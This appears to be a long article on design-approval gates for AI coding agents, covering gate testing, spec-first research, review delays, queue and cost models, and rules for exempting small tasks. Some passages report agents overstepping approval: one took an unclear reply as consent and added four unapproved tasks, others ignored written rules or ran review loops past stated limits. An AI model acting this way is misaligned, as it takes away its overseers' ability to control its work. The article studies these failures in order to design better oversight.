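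Claude Code 2.1.88, by contrast, stopped the model from entering plan mode when users could reach the session through a messaging service such as Telegram. Those users might not see the approval dialog, which would leave the session stuck in plan mode. The restriction keeps the work moving, but the model can't ask for approval when its user is hardest to reach, so a team that requires a gate should prefer to let the session stall.

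### A test for the gate

A team can check its gate in an afternoon with a disposable copy of a project and access to the session records.

1. Write down the versions of the harness and skills, the model, the permission mode and the start-up options. The results apply only to this combination.
2. Check that the instructions arrive. The session record should show the gate's text in the model's context. Anthropic also recommends running the same prompts in fresh sessions with the skill on and off. If the results don't differ, the skill may not be reaching the model.
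3. Make several ordinary requests, including one so small that a design seems pointless, and withhold approval. Compare the files with the original copy and look for any edit the agent attempted. An instruction-enforced gate needs many runs: even 60 without a failure can't quite rule out a failure rate of 5%.
4. If software enforces the gate, ask the agent directly to make a harmless edit before approval, using each kind of tool it has. The record must show that the harness refused the attempt. If the model declines to try, the test reveals nothing about the block.
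5. Answer the design with a question, and then with a request for changes. The code should stay the same both times. Approve the design and confirm that work begins, then make an unrelated request in the same session to see whether the gate returns.
6. Start again, compress the conversation before approving anything, and repeat the request.
7. Run the task with nobody available to answer, and check that the outcome is the one the team chose.

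The team should repeat the test whenever it updates the harness, the model or the skills, because an update can change the gate even if the team's settings stay the same. For example, in Claude Code versions 2.1.212 to 2.1.217, plan mode required a person to approve every shell command outside the read-only set. From the next version, the classifier again made that decision where auto mode was available. If a skill comes in a plugin, Anthropic's `claude plugin eval` command can automate part of the test by running prompts with and without the plugin and failing the build if the score is too low.

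## Does approving a design first lead to better software?

A gate that stops the agent every time may still make no difference to the software. Arguments for gates often run together three effects that need separate evidence:

- The agent writes a design and builds from it. This could help even if nobody reads the design.
- A person corrects the design, for example by supplying a fact that the agent couldn't find in the code.
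- The agent writes no code until the person has answered, so the correction arrives before there is anything to redo.

With the retries in `client.py`, writing a design might lead the agent to notice that repeating a payment request is dangerous. A person reviewing the design might add that the payment server already rejects duplicates. Because the agent can't write code until the design is approved, it learns this before it has built its own protection against them. A team that adopts a gate gets the effects of the writing, the review and the block together, so it can't tell which improved the software. This matters because writing the design takes only computing time, while the review and the block need a person.

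### Writing the design down

*SpecFirst* (Chen, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tested the first effect with no person involved. It had four models rebuild 200 existing command-line programs, including SQLite, from the documentation and from running the originals, without seeing the source code. In the ordinary set-up, one agent explored the program and wrote the replacement in the same session. In the other, one agent explored the program and wrote a spec of its options, output, error messages and edge cases, and a second agent built the replacement from that spec. Hidden tests then compared each replacement with the original.

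| Model | Tests passed without a spec | Tests passed with a spec | Programs where the spec version did better / worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 33.7% | 40.8% | 130 / 58 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 27.5% | 31.4% | 121 / 67 |
| GPT-5.5 | 59.0% | 65.1% | 150 / 38 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 39.1% | 41.8% | 119 / 69 |

These gains are modest, at three to seven percentage points, but chance can't plausibly explain them. One failure suggests how a spec helps. While rebuilding a template tool without a spec, GPT-5.5 listed the tool's groups of functions early in the session, but it never mentioned six of those groups again and left them all out, which alone caused 126 tests to fail.

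However, the agents in this study could settle almost any question by running the original program. In ordinary work, the missing facts are often known only to particular people. The spec condition also included an extra session of exploration. Chen and colleagues point out that the ordinary agents stopped on their own long before the turn limit, so a higher limit wouldn't have helped them. But their main comparison has no condition in which a separate agent explored and left no spec.

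InfoQ's *When Spec-Driven Development Pays Off* (2026) describes smaller experiments that include a control of this kind. On ten types of single-function task, two strong models scored 59% when they wrote code directly, 92% when they wrote a spec first, and 95% when they reasoned through the edge cases first without writing a spec. So on small tasks, most of the benefit seems to come from the reasoning, with little added by the spec itself.

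The harder task was a banking service with 20 rules, such as never applying the same transfer twice. A weak model scored 23.8% whether it wrote code directly or wrote a spec and code in response to one prompt. It scored 45% when it wrote the spec first and then coded from it in a fresh step. This is only weak support for the two-stage process in Superpowers, because a gap that large could easily be luck with a sample of four (p≈0.18), and the better condition also ran the model twice. A strong model gained only about two points from the spec because it could already do the task.

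An approved spec might also help code reviewers later. In the same article, five developers reviewed two versions of the banking service and found about half of the defects with or without the spec. With the spec, they could tie 81% of their findings to a particular requirement. Without it, they repeatedly wrote that they couldn't tell whether a behaviour was intended. The spec therefore helped them decide what counted as a defect.

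The amount of detail in a design can matter a great deal, but the most dramatic figures are misleading. He, Chen and Cao (2026), in *From What to How*, gave seven models the requirements for 30 small Java projects, with different amounts of design information. For the largest DeepSeek-R1 model, the chance that at least one of five attempts passed every test was zero with the requirements alone, 6% with a class diagram, and 76% with a code skeleton. A class diagram shows the program's parts and how they relate, while a code skeleton gives the functions' names and inputs but leaves them empty. The skeleton's result is misleading because the tests call functions by the exact names it supplies, so working code that uses other names fails. The models are also old, the newest dating from January 2025.

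The errors models made when working from the diagrams are more relevant to an approval gate. The design for a paper-review system let a person be both an author and a reviewer, but one model wrote code that allowed each person only one role. Someone could have approved that design and received software that didn't match it.

Training can also make models work in stages. In *Lifecycle-Aware code generation*, Xing, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained small models to write requirements, a state machine and pseudocode before the code. Correctness rose by up to 75% over the same model before training. That figure combines the effects of the documents and the training, although generating code in several steps also worked better than generating it in one.

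### Review by a second model

Superpowers used to have a helper agent review each design document and plan, propose fixes and read the result again, up to three times. Agents skipped this review before version 5.0.1. For version 5.0.6, the project compared plans written with and without the review, using five versions and five trials of each. According to the release post, which Claude wrote, the quality scores were identical. The reviewer found three to five faults per run, but this was the "same as a quick manual read-through". The project replaced the review with a checklist that the agent uses to check its own document for leftover placeholders, contradictions, work outside the request and ambiguous sentences.

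Identical scores from so few trials don't prove that the review was useless. The post doesn't describe the tasks or the scoring, and a coarse scale can give the same score to a good plan and a slightly better one. Only the plans were scored, so the results don't show whether the finished software would have differed.

The comparison also doesn't measure the effect of human approval, because the only thing that changed was whether a second model read the document. That model works from roughly the same information as the first. It can detect that two paragraphs contradict each other, but not that the person wanted an iOS app if nobody has said so. A person can reject a consistent, complete and well-written design because it is for the wrong product. To measure the value of that check, the project would have had to vary whether a person saw the plan.

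A model reviewer's fault count is hard to interpret. Abdo and Brom (2026), in *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow*, studied a process in which a model checked each document and a person then had to approve it. They told the reviewer that "no defect found" would usually be the right answer, but it gave that answer in only 5 of 111 reports. In its first review, it reported at least one fault serious enough to block progress in 15 of 20 documents. Nobody independently checked which faults were real, so the reviewer may have caught many errors or simply been too strict.

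### Answers to the agent's questions

There is stronger evidence that agents build the wrong thing when they lack information, and that asking for it helps. *SWE-Clar* uses 100 tasks adapted from real jobs on the freelance site Upwork, each of which paid at least $4,000. One model plays the client and knows the full requirements, while the coding agent starts with an incomplete request. The researchers ran two coding models under three conditions, and *SWE-Clar* gives the share of tasks in which the software passed every test:

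| Condition | GPT-5.6 Luna | GLM-5.3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| No contact with the client | 6% | 5% |
| Questions to the client before coding | 49% | 39% |
| Full requirements from the start | 75% | 71% |

These two were among the weakest of the nine models in the study, but with the full requirements they did at least as well as the strongest model, GPT-6 Astra, which scored 67% after asking its own questions. On work like this, having complete requirements can help as much as using a much better model.

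The figures probably exaggerate what a real conversation would achieve. The simulated client never forgets a requirement, and another model checks each reply before the agent sees it. The tests also depend on details such as how to start the program and what format its output takes, and the agent learns some of these from the client. An agent that never talks to the client could write usable software and still fail the tests.

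This experiment bears on the second effect, but the client answers questions and doesn't approve a design. After the conversation, the researchers quizzed each agent on the requirements in a separate session. Depending on the model, the agents got 2.8% to 6.4% of the requirements wrong even though the client had fully explained them. If an agent wrote such a misunderstanding into a design, the person would have a chance to correct it. Correcting it could help, because the code met 34% to 68% of the requirements that agents explained wrongly, compared with 86% to 91% of those they explained correctly. But for 6% to 8% of all requirements, the agent gave a correct explanation and then wrote code that failed, which design review could not have prevented.

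In *Asking What Matters*, agents questioned a simulated user before fixing problems in existing software. Their performance often levelled off or fell as they asked more questions. The extra answers tended to be irrelevant or unusable, and they took up space in the model's context.

Experiments with real people are harder to find. In *Understanding Specification-Driven Code Generation with LLMs*, Rosa, Moreno-Lumbreras and colleagues (2026) plan to have developers describe a programming problem, correct the tests that a model writes from the description, and then let the model write the code. The paper is a study design accepted before data collection, and its results don't appear to be out yet. Because every participant will use the same process, the results may show which corrections go with success, but they can't show how the developers would have done without it.

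*Spec-Driven Development* (2026) cites controlled studies in which specs refined by people reduced errors by up to 50%. This is the best result from other researchers' work, and it combines the effect of having a spec with the effect of a person refining it.

### Does it matter when the answer arrives?

The third effect, the block itself, depends on timing. If a late correction helps an agent as much as an early one, the agent doesn't need to wait. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) removed one piece of information from each task and supplied it automatically at a set point between 10% and 90% of the way through the expected number of actions.

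The clearest result came from tasks in which agents used external software services. When the instructions left out the goal, the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeded was 0.40 if the agent never received it, compared with 0.80 with complete instructions. The chance was 0.78 if the goal arrived 10% of the way through the task, 0.50 at 30% and 0.39 at 70%. These tasks took only 6 to 20 actions, so the 10% point came after the first or second action. Waiting a few more actions, until the 30% point, removed about three quarters of the benefit.

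Late answers did less harm in programming. On tasks that involved repairing existing code, an agent missing a constraint scored 0.56 if it never received it, 0.81 if it received it 10% of the way through the task, and 0.68 at 90%. An agent can rewrite code after a late correction, but it may be unable to undo an action such as sending a message. Late answers still led to more wasted actions, so for code, a block may do more to reduce rework than to improve the final result. But the coding part of the study had only 18 task variants, all of them repairs, and a mistaken goal could do more damage in a new program.

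In these experiments, answering an agent's question after its first action or two worked nearly as well as giving it complete instructions at the start, so the agent didn't strictly have to wait before acting. But it is difficult to get agents to ask that early. In a separate test on office tasks, GPT-5.2 asked a question in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. A hard approval gate would force the exchange to happen first, although newer models may time their questions better.

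*Before the First Edit?* (2026) comes closer to testing a gate on real coding work. It compared gate policies and recorded whether guidance reached the agent before its first code change. But it ran each combination of task and policy only once, and it states that the experiment can't estimate a general effect on task success.

### What practitioners report

Developers who use agents heavily seem to value plans. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) cites research in which experienced developers controlled agents by writing prompts, approving plans and checking results, and relied less on reading every line. In Scott Logic's *Putting Spec Kit Through Its Paces* (2025), the author recalls that an earlier plan-first method made it possible to build larger pieces of software at a time.

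Atlassian's *Spec Driven Development with Rovo Dev* argues that planning first prevents rework. In its example, an agent asked to "implement user permissions" guesses wrong and writes polished code that somebody has to redo. The example is believable, but it can't show how much rework a plan prevents, and Atlassian sells the tool it recommends.

Böckeler, who tried Kiro, Spec Kit and Tessl in September 2025, thought it was valuable to write a structured spec before the code. But according to a summary of *Understanding Spec-Driven-Development*, she found that the tools created too much to review, gave a false sense of control and didn't adapt well to problems of different sizes. When she asked Kiro to fix a small bug, it produced four user stories with 16 acceptance criteria.

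Her complaints are more about long documents than about approval itself, and a gate that accepts a two-sentence design would avoid some of them. She also acknowledged the limits of a short trial, explaining in *Understanding Spec-Driven-Development* that a realistic evaluation needs problems of several sizes, new and existing codebases, and a proper reading of every document the tools produce. The tools have also changed since then.

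Tornhill, in *A Blast from the Past*, objects that developers learn what a program should do partly by building it, so approving a design first fixes decisions before anyone understands them. Brooker (2026), an engineer at Amazon Web Services, which makes Kiro, replies in effect that a spec doesn't have to stay fixed, because the team keeps revising it instead of the code and the agent makes each round faster.

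The Upwork conversations behind *SWE-Clar* partly support both of them. On average, 69% of the requirements missing from a client's first request came up in the first quarter of the conversation. An early discussion would catch most of them, but a single approval at the start would miss the rest. The timestamps don't show when coding began, so it's unclear how many requirements were discovered by building the software.

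Abdo and Brom provide an unusually detailed record of work under human approval gates. It covers nine features in seven projects, including books and a research paper as well as software. Five of the features were finished by the time of the study. Rework still occurred under the gates. In one project, an agent asked whether to keep a chapter's figures or replace them and took an unclear reply as consent. It added four tasks to the approved list and went ahead, even though a model reviewer had flagged them as unapproved. Abdo and Brom later objected and had the change reversed. They do not claim that the gates improved the results, because they designed the process, were its only users, and had no comparison group.

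Comparing gated and ungated work from ordinary projects wouldn't solve this, because people choose what to gate. According to Abdo and Brom's summary, *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* (2026) drew on 21 interviews and 266 repositories and found that developers use specs selectively. Agents reportedly behave more reliably with specs, but planning and review take more work. If developers reserve specs for work they expect to be hard, gated work can have worse results than ungated work even when the gate helps.

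Suppose a gate prevents a third of the rework on the tasks it covers. Without a gate, 45% of a team's hard tasks and 15% of its easy tasks need rework. If the team gates only the hard tasks, their rework rate falls to 30%. The gated tasks still have twice the rework rate of the ungated ones, even though the gate is working.

The bias can also run the other way. Someone who takes the time to read a design may also test the result more carefully. If a person drops a bad idea at the gate, it never becomes a failed feature. Whether that counts as a success for the gate depends on how the team keeps records.

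### An experiment on the human gate

Researchers would have to assign tasks at random to separate the three effects. Developers would submit real requests from their own projects and predict how hard each one would be. The researchers would assign each request to one of four conditions only after the developer had made that prediction.

| Condition | Before coding | The person's part | Edits before the person answers |
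|---|---|---|---|
| No design | The agent thinks through edge cases but writes no design | Sees only the finished code | Allowed |
| Unread design | The agent writes a design, and a fresh session builds from it | Sees only the finished code | Allowed |
| Design with comments | Same as the unread design | Must answer the design, while the agent keeps working | Allowed |
| Gate | Same as the unread design | Must answer the design | Refused by the harness |

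The difference between the first two conditions measures the value of the design. The third condition adds comments, which measures the value of a person's corrections, and the fourth adds the gate, which measures the value of making the agent wait for them. The person has to answer in both of the last two conditions, because otherwise the gate might produce better results only by making people read. The harness should enforce the block, since an agent that ignored a written rule would make the comparison less clear. All four conditions also need the same computing budget, or the extra session could account for any improvement.

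Before the assignment, each developer would write a private list of what the software must do. Someone outside the project would turn that list into tests of behaviour that don't depend on the names inside the code. Reviewers who don't know the condition would judge the code, and the researchers would track the hours people spent on reading, waiting and rework over the following month. Abandoned tasks would stay in the results under their original condition. The researchers would use the difficulty predictions to check whether the gate helps only on tasks that people already choose to gate.

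The study would have to be much larger than the toolmakers' tests. If half the tasks succeed without the gate, researchers need about 390 tasks in each condition for an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 60%, or about 95 to detect a rise to 70%. Several tasks from the same developer provide less information than the same number from different developers, so the real totals would be higher. A simulated client like the one in *SWE-Clar* would make a cheap pilot, but it couldn't replace the developers, because it is given every requirement in advance and lacks the reasons a person might have for approving a design without reading it.

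## How much time does the gate cost?

A design approval gate adds delay while the agent writes the design, the design waits for the person, the person reads it, and the agent revises it if the person wants changes. Each step adds to the elapsed time, but not always to the person's working time or the cost of running the model.

| Part of the delay | Person's working time | Model cost |
|---|---|---|
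| Writing the design | Answering the agent's questions | Yes |
| Waiting for the person | None | A little, after a long pause |
| Reading | All of it | None |
| Revising | Explaining the change and checking the result | Yes |

If a design arrives at six in the evening and a reviewer spends five minutes reading it at nine the next morning, the gate adds 15 hours of elapsed time but only five minutes of work. The delay may not matter if nobody needs the software sooner. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) looked at deployed agents of many kinds, and only 5 of its 20 detailed cases needed real-time responses. Some teams ran their requests in hourly or overnight batches.

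### Measured delays

*TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) provides the best figures on waiting, drawn from 4,265 sessions of 43 developers' everyday use of Claude Code and Codex. The median pause before a person's next message was 1.4 minutes. One pause in ten lasted more than 20.6 minutes, and one in a hundred more than 13.9 hours. These long pauses pulled the mean up to 46.7 minutes. The agents took 4.3 minutes on average to respond to a request.

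These figures measure how long people take to get back to an agent. They cover every kind of pause, including lunch and time spent reading finished code, so they are only a rough guide to how long a design would wait for approval. But they suggest that a gate's typical delay can be very different from its average delay.

In *Waypoint*, a controlled study of reading and revising plans, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) had 16 developers plan two features for an unfamiliar open-source bookmark manager. They planned one feature with the ordinary plan mode of Claude Code or Codex and the other with Waypoint, an editor extension that highlights a plan's assumptions and decisions and lets the person comment on each one. The time from the first plan to approval, including the agent's revisions, averaged 8.2 minutes in ordinary plan mode and 18.0 minutes in Waypoint. Developers asked for 21 rounds of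 revision in each condition, but they raised more points with Waypoint (83 against 54).

The developers stayed at the screen throughout, so these times include little of the waiting that Zhu and colleagues measured. The features also had to be small enough to plan in one session. Bigger projects can take much longer. According to Larridin's summary of a podcast interview, Vincent once spent four and a half hours brainstorming before any code existed, though the agent spent some of that time doing research.

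Data on how long designs wait for approval in ordinary teams is hard to find, but some exists for finished code. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined performance fixes that agents submitted to software projects. The median time to a decision was 1.2 hours for merged fixes and 24.3 hours for rejected ones. Some of the longer delays ended without a human decision, because one of the agents, Devin, closes its own submissions after a week without activity.

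The blog post *Every layer of review makes you 10x slower* (apenwarr, 2026) gives a more pessimistic estimate. By its rule of thumb, a 30-minute bug fix takes five hours if a colleague has to review it, and about a week if a team of architects must approve a design first. Almost all the extra time is waiting, so an agent that writes the fix in three minutes barely changes the total. The rule is based on experience in companies, without supporting data. The 1.2-hour median suggests that five hours is too long for many small changes, although people probably decide fastest on the easy ones.

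Waiting for approval adds little to the cost of running the model, though the next message costs more if the prompt cache has expired. Zhu and colleagues found that the cache began to expire after pauses of about five minutes and had almost always expired after an hour. They estimated that these pauses accounted for at most 12.8% of the total cost, or about 19 cents for each message affected.

Automated review can take far more time. In the release post for Superpowers 5.0.4, Claude reported that a second model's review of a complex spec could use more tokens than writing the spec. The reviewer would flag one section as less detailed than another, which forced another round of edits. The release cut the maximum number of review rounds from five to three and instructed the reviewer to raise only problems that would matter during the build. It is safer to enforce a round limit in software than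 to state it in a prompt. Abdo and Brom cite a study in which loops exceeded limits stated only in the prompt, including one that ran 67 rounds against a limit of 30.

### When the gate saves time

A gate saves time on average when

p × d × (L − E) > C

- p is the chance that the design is wrong.
- d is the chance that the reviewer notices.
- L is the cost of fixing the error after coding.
- E is the cost of fixing it before coding.
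- C is the cost of the gate itself, which the team pays for every design, right or wrong.

The gate helps only when the design is wrong and the reviewer catches the error, which happens in p × d of cases. The team then spends E instead of L. If the reviewer misses the error, the team still spends L, plus the time the gate took.

Suppose that one design in five is wrong, that an error takes 60 minutes to fix after coding and 5 minutes before, and that the gate takes 8 minutes. These numbers are invented for illustration.

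| Errors the reviewer notices | Average saving per design | Cost of the gate | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 11 minutes | 8 minutes | 3 minutes saved |
| 73% | 8 minutes | 8 minutes | Break-even |
| Half | 5.5 minutes | 8 minutes | 2.5 minutes lost |

The same gate therefore saves time with a careful reviewer and wastes it with one who misses half the errors.

All the times have to be of the same kind, either the person's working minutes or elapsed time. If the table counts working minutes, L includes noticing the problem, explaining it and checking the new version, but not the time the agent spends rewriting code. A gate can reduce the person's workload and still delay the software. Suppose each response from the person takes an extra 20 minutes to arrive. A correction needs another response whether it comes before or after coding, so E and L both rise by 20 minutes and the difference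 between them stays the same. In elapsed time, the gate now takes 28 minutes, while the saving is still at most 11.

L is also an average, and a few mistakes that take very long to fix can raise it a lot. If 19 errors take 30 minutes each to fix and a twentieth takes ten and a half hours, the average is 60 minutes. A team that recorded only ten of these errors would have about a 60% chance of missing the longest one. It would then estimate L at 30 minutes and conclude that even a perfect reviewer couldn't justify the gate.

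Faster agents reduce L. On the podcast Rebuild, Vincent said he no longer feels bad when he discovers that his design is completely wrong and starts over. In the study by Felder and colleagues, an agent took an average of 15 minutes and $3.29 to build a feature from an ordinary plan. If a wrong design wasted only those 15 minutes, the 8.2-minute review would have to prevent a rebuild more than 55% of the time to save time overall. (The 8.2 minutes already include revisions, so E is zero here.) If discovering and explaining the mistake took another 45 minutes, the threshold would fall to 14%. As rebuilding gets faster, the case for the gate depends more on how long people take to find out that something is wrong.

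A team can estimate p × d, without knowing p or d separately, by counting the designs in which the reviewer corrected something that would otherwise have led to rework. In ordinary plan mode, the developers in the Waypoint study corrected or added required behaviour seven times in 16 sessions. Even if each correction came from a different session and prevented a complete rebuild, the rate would be 44%, above the second threshold but below the first. The developers also made seven requests about how to build the feature, which are harder to value because the software might have worked without them.

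Felder and colleagues also had agents build the features 16 times without a plan. All 16 versions passed every test, as did all 32 built from approved plans. So on these tasks, the gate prevented no error that the tests could detect. But the requests were unusually clear, with written requirements and a list of what to leave out, and the tests didn't cover the interface. One planned version passed them even though the agent had stopped after the server code, without building the web and mobile parts.

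The break-even rule counts only rework. Vincent also argued on Rebuild that planning up front means the agent needs less supervision afterwards. If approving a design lets someone leave an agent alone for two hours, the gate may be worth the time even when the design was right from the start. A team could account for this by subtracting the saved supervision time from C.

### One person, many agents

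The wait grows when several agents depend on one person. In the simplest queue model, the mean time from submitting a design to getting a decision is

1 / (capacity − arrivals)

Capacity is the number of designs the person can review in an hour, and arrivals is the number agents submit in the same hour. If a review takes ten minutes on average, capacity is six designs an hour.

| Designs submitted per hour | Mean time to a decision | Part spent waiting |
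|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 minutes | 2 minutes |
| 3 | 20 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 5 | 60 minutes | 50 minutes |
| 5.5 | 120 minutes | 110 minutes |

When five designs arrive an hour instead of three, the delay triples, even though the reviewer can still keep up. This happens because designs arrive in bunches, and a reviewer with little spare time takes a long time to clear each bunch.

The model assumes that designs arrive randomly and independently, that most reviews are short but a few are very long, and that one person reviews the designs in order and does nothing else. It gives a long-run average, so it may not fit a single afternoon. Some of these assumptions make the delay look too long. If every review took exactly ten minutes, the average delay at five designs an hour would be 35 minutes instead of 60. An agent waiting at the gate also can't submit another design, so with five agents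 the queue never holds more than five designs, and even the last of them should get a decision in about 50 minutes on average.

Assuming that the person does nothing else understates the delay. Someone who can spend only half of each hour on reviews can review three designs an hour, and if three arrive every hour, the queue keeps growing.

When the person is nearly at capacity, a small change in review time greatly changes how long a decision takes. Cutting the average review from ten minutes to eight raises capacity to 7.5 designs an hour, and with five designs arriving each hour, the mean time to a decision drops from 60 minutes to 24. More thorough reviews increase that time. With three designs arriving each hour, the 8.2-minute reviews in the Waypoint study would give a mean of 14 minutes, and the 18-minute reviews would give three hours. This comparison is rough because both review times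 include the agent's revisions, during which the person could have been reading something else.

Ronacher argues in *the final bottleneck* that when one part of a pipeline becomes much faster, one option is to limit what enters the pipeline. Pi, for example, automatically closes code submissions from people its maintainers don't trust. A team with a design gate could limit its input by running fewer agents. Once designs arrive as fast as the person can review them, adding another agent lengthens the queue without increasing the amount of work finished.

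### A nine-hour stall

One Superpowers session sat idle for almost nine hours because the coordinating agent stopped to ask the person a question about the plan that it could have settled itself, according to the August 2026 notes for version 6.3.0 in Releasebot. This happened during building, not at the design gate.

Since that release, the coordinating agent settles most conflicts and ambiguities itself, records its decisions and continues. It stops only for destructive or irreversible actions. This means it may decide against the person's wishes, and the person may not find out until they read the record. To reduce that risk, each plan now points to the design, so the agent can check what the person approved before it decides.

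The same remedy won't work for the approval itself, because a design gate exists to get the person's decision. But the stall shows why a design should settle foreseeable conflicts while the person is still there to answer. Otherwise, the same question may come up when nobody is available.

### A gate that caught nothing new

In *The Tax on the Happy Path*, the programmer Christopher Meiklejohn (2026) describes building a gate for his project Zabriskie and later removing it. He had spent months watching agents acknowledge written rules and then break them. His gate required a permit file for every proposed change, listing the parts of the code it could touch, its risk level and the tests that supported it. Riskier changes also needed a proof file with the results of those tests. Software blocked the merge if anything was missing or out of date.

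Across a hundred runs, or roughly a week of work, the gate reported four failures. All four were failed tests that the project's ordinary test jobs also caught. The rules about scope and risk never blocked anything.

The gate took more time as the project moved faster. Each time a developer or agent updated a branch from the main codebase, the proof became invalid and the tests had to run again. In a busy week, this could happen five or six times on one branch.

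Even if the gate caught nothing in a hundred runs that other checks missed, it could still make such a catch in up to about 3% of runs, and preventing one disaster might justify many repeated tests. The count also can't show whether agents stayed within scope because they had to declare it. Still, Meiklejohn had good reason to remove a gate that mostly repeated other checks.

Meiklejohn's result doesn't apply directly to a design gate. His gate ran at merge time, which he calls "the most expensive place to check anything", and it ran tests the project would have run anyway. A design gate comes before any code is written and can catch a mistaken aim, which ordinary tests don't check for.

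His two questions do apply here: whether the gate catches failures that other checks would miss, and whether passing it takes less time, over the life of the project, than dealing with the failures it prevents. A team can find out by recording how long each review takes, what the reviewer changed, and whether another check would have caught the problem just as early.

A longer wait for approval can also create more work. If a design waits two days while colleagues change the code it depends on, the agent has to check it again, and the person may need to approve a new version. Waiting designs go out of date sooner in fast-moving projects.

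### Ways to shorten the delay

Exempting small tasks is the most obvious way to save time, but a team can also speed up approval for the tasks that still need it.

The agent can save time by writing shorter plans. Since version 6.4.2, Superpowers plans have contained decisions, such as what a function takes in and what a test must check, instead of most of the code. In the project's test, planning took a quarter of the time it had before and about a third of the tokens. The test recreated a session in which the agent tried to build the entire project during planning, so the usual saving is probably smaller. Software built from the shorter plans did as well as before in a test with planted defects.

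A simple word limit is riskier. In experiments for *Superpowers 6*, word limits cut the plans' test content by 62%, even though code didn't count towards the limit. The tests specify what the software has to do, so a reviewer may need them more than the code. Waypoint keeps the detail but hides it until the reader opens it.

The agent can also ask fewer questions. In Superpowers 7.0.2, it proposes its own answer when a question isn't worth asking, and the person can correct it. If the request leaves no questions open, the agent's first message is a short design. Proposed answers save the person typing, but the person has to notice any wrong assumption in the text. Someone who would have answered "iOS" without hesitation might skim past a line that says the app will run in a browser. In the break-even rule, fewer questions reduce C but may also reduce d.

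Grouping decisions avoids repeated waits. Zhu and colleagues measured a one-in-ten chance of a pause longer than 20.6 minutes. At that rate, asking ten questions one at a time gives about a 65% chance of at least one such pause, assuming the pauses are independent. Abdo and Brom's workflow is at the slow end because it asks one question per message at the first stage and requires approval of four documents before building starts. Superpowers 7.0.0 introduced a check in which a fresh agent reads the design as if it had to build it and lists what is still unclear. The main agent settles the minor points and asks the person the important questions in one round. The drawback of grouping is that later questions can't build on earlier answers, so if the first answer changes the platform, the remaining questions may no longer make sense.

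A reviewer can also approve a design with corrections and let the agent start without a second review. McQuaid (2026) prefers this for finished code, trusting the other person to read and resolve the comments before merging. An agent may misunderstand a correction, though, and nobody would check. In the Waypoint study, the approved plans left out only two of the changes developers requested. But the developers could keep asking until the plan was right, so the agents' first revisions may have missed more. A team could skip the second review for a changed number or name and require one when the correction affects the approach.

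The person can do other work while the agent writes, and the agent can research or draft a design for another task while it waits for approval. This doesn't shorten the delay for the first task, and the person has to remember what each design was about when they return to it. Designs can also queue up. If agents prepare 12 designs overnight and each takes ten minutes to review, a person who starts at nine will finish at eleven. Agents can start building each design as soon as it is approved, so it makes sense to review the designs for the longest builds first.

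## Should every change have to wait for approval?

Exempting small tasks would save waiting time, but someone has to decide which tasks are small before anyone has examined them closely. Superpowers has changed its policy on this several times since February 2026. Some developers let simple changes skip approval, Anthropic recommends sending risky ones to a more senior reviewer, and some toolmakers would drop the separate planning step.

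### The case for gating everything

Version 4.3.0 of Superpowers required an approved design for every task, even a configuration change. The best argument for this is that nobody can reliably tell at the start how simple a request is. Adding retries to `client.py` sounds like a few lines of work, but someone has to decide what happens to payments. An agent that misses the difficult decision will call the task simple, and so will exempt some tasks that badly need a design. Claude (2026) had dismissed the design process as overkill for the to-do list, and a rule without exceptions doesn't let the agent make that judgement.

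When a task really is small, the design can be two sentences, which take little time to read. But the agent still has to wait for a reply, and for a change of colour the wait can easily be longer than the work.

Osmani writes in *The Factory Model* that when dozens of agents work in parallel, each one misinterprets a vague requirement in a slightly different way, and a poor architectural decision affects all of their work. This is a good reason to require approval for a design that many agents will share, but not for a change that one agent can make and undo in a minute.

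### The case for letting small changes through

In *Four Ways to Plan Agent Work, and When to Switch*, bitbytebit skips planning and prompts the agent directly for changes of up to about 15 lines that are easy to verify. Three recent examples were doubling the thickness of a border, raising the default radius for ad targeting from 15 km to 25 km, and showing dashboard statistics with an existing component. A person can check results like these about as fast as a description of them, so an approval gate would save almost no rework.

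The ad radius change shows why the number of lines is a poor measure of risk. Anyone can confirm in seconds that the default is now 25 km, but it's harder to tell whether the new radius should apply to campaigns already running, or whether advertisers who never chose a radius will end up paying to reach people too far away to be customers. A thicker border raises no such questions. The developer may have settled the questions about the radius before writing the prompt, which is an advantage of having a person decide what can skip the gate.

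### Three paths, each with an approval

In June 2026, Vincent acknowledged in *Superpowers 6* that users complained most about the collection's token use, and that it made building slower. Two months later, version 6.3.0 reduced the paperwork for small tasks. The agent now had to sort each request into one of three paths before asking its first question. The table combines the definitions in that version of *brainstorming* with the decisions UT Austin assigns to the person.

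| Path | Kind of task | What the agent presents | What the person decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spike | Finding out whether something is possible | The question and how to test it, in two or three sentences | Is this worth investigating? |
| Bounded | A well-defined change to existing code | A short design in chat | Is this the right change? |
| Architectural | A new project or subsystem, or a change to interfaces that other code depends on | A design in sections, then a written spec | Are the design and its interfaces acceptable? |

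All three paths include an approval. For a spike, "a nod is enough". The agent then reports an answer and labels any code it wrote as throwaway. If the person wants to keep that code, the agent must treat this as a new request, with its own path and approval.

A task counts as bounded only if the agent can read the code it is going to change. Knowing how similar apps usually work isn't enough. By this rule, a new to-do list app is architectural and needs a written spec and an implementation plan. But the same file gives a to-do list as an example of a task whose design may be two sentences in chat, so the agent has to choose between two instructions.

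The agent can move a task to a heavier path while working on it, but never to a lighter one. Suppose it has classified the payment retries as bounded and then discovers that making them safe requires a new field in a message that three other services read. The change now affects a shared interface, so the agent must stop, tell the person, and follow the architectural path.

The one-way rule makes sense because too light a path can hide an important decision, while too heavy a path only wastes some time on an easy task. The rule also stops an agent from switching to a lighter process halfway through to finish sooner. The skill's instructions explicitly rule out the excuse "It grew, but I'm almost done".

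The weak point is that the agent does the sorting when it knows least about the task. The upgrade can't fully correct this because the agent must first notice the complexity it missed at the start. If it thinks resending any request is harmless, it has no reason to stop. As safeguards, the skill requires the agent to choose the heavier path when in doubt and to announce its choice so that the person can override it. The announcement helps only if the person knows enough about the code to disagree.

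Even so, a sorting error in version 6.3.0 does limited damage. The person may get a design that is too short, perhaps one that doesn't mention payments, but still gets a chance to stop the work.

### An exemption, and second thoughts

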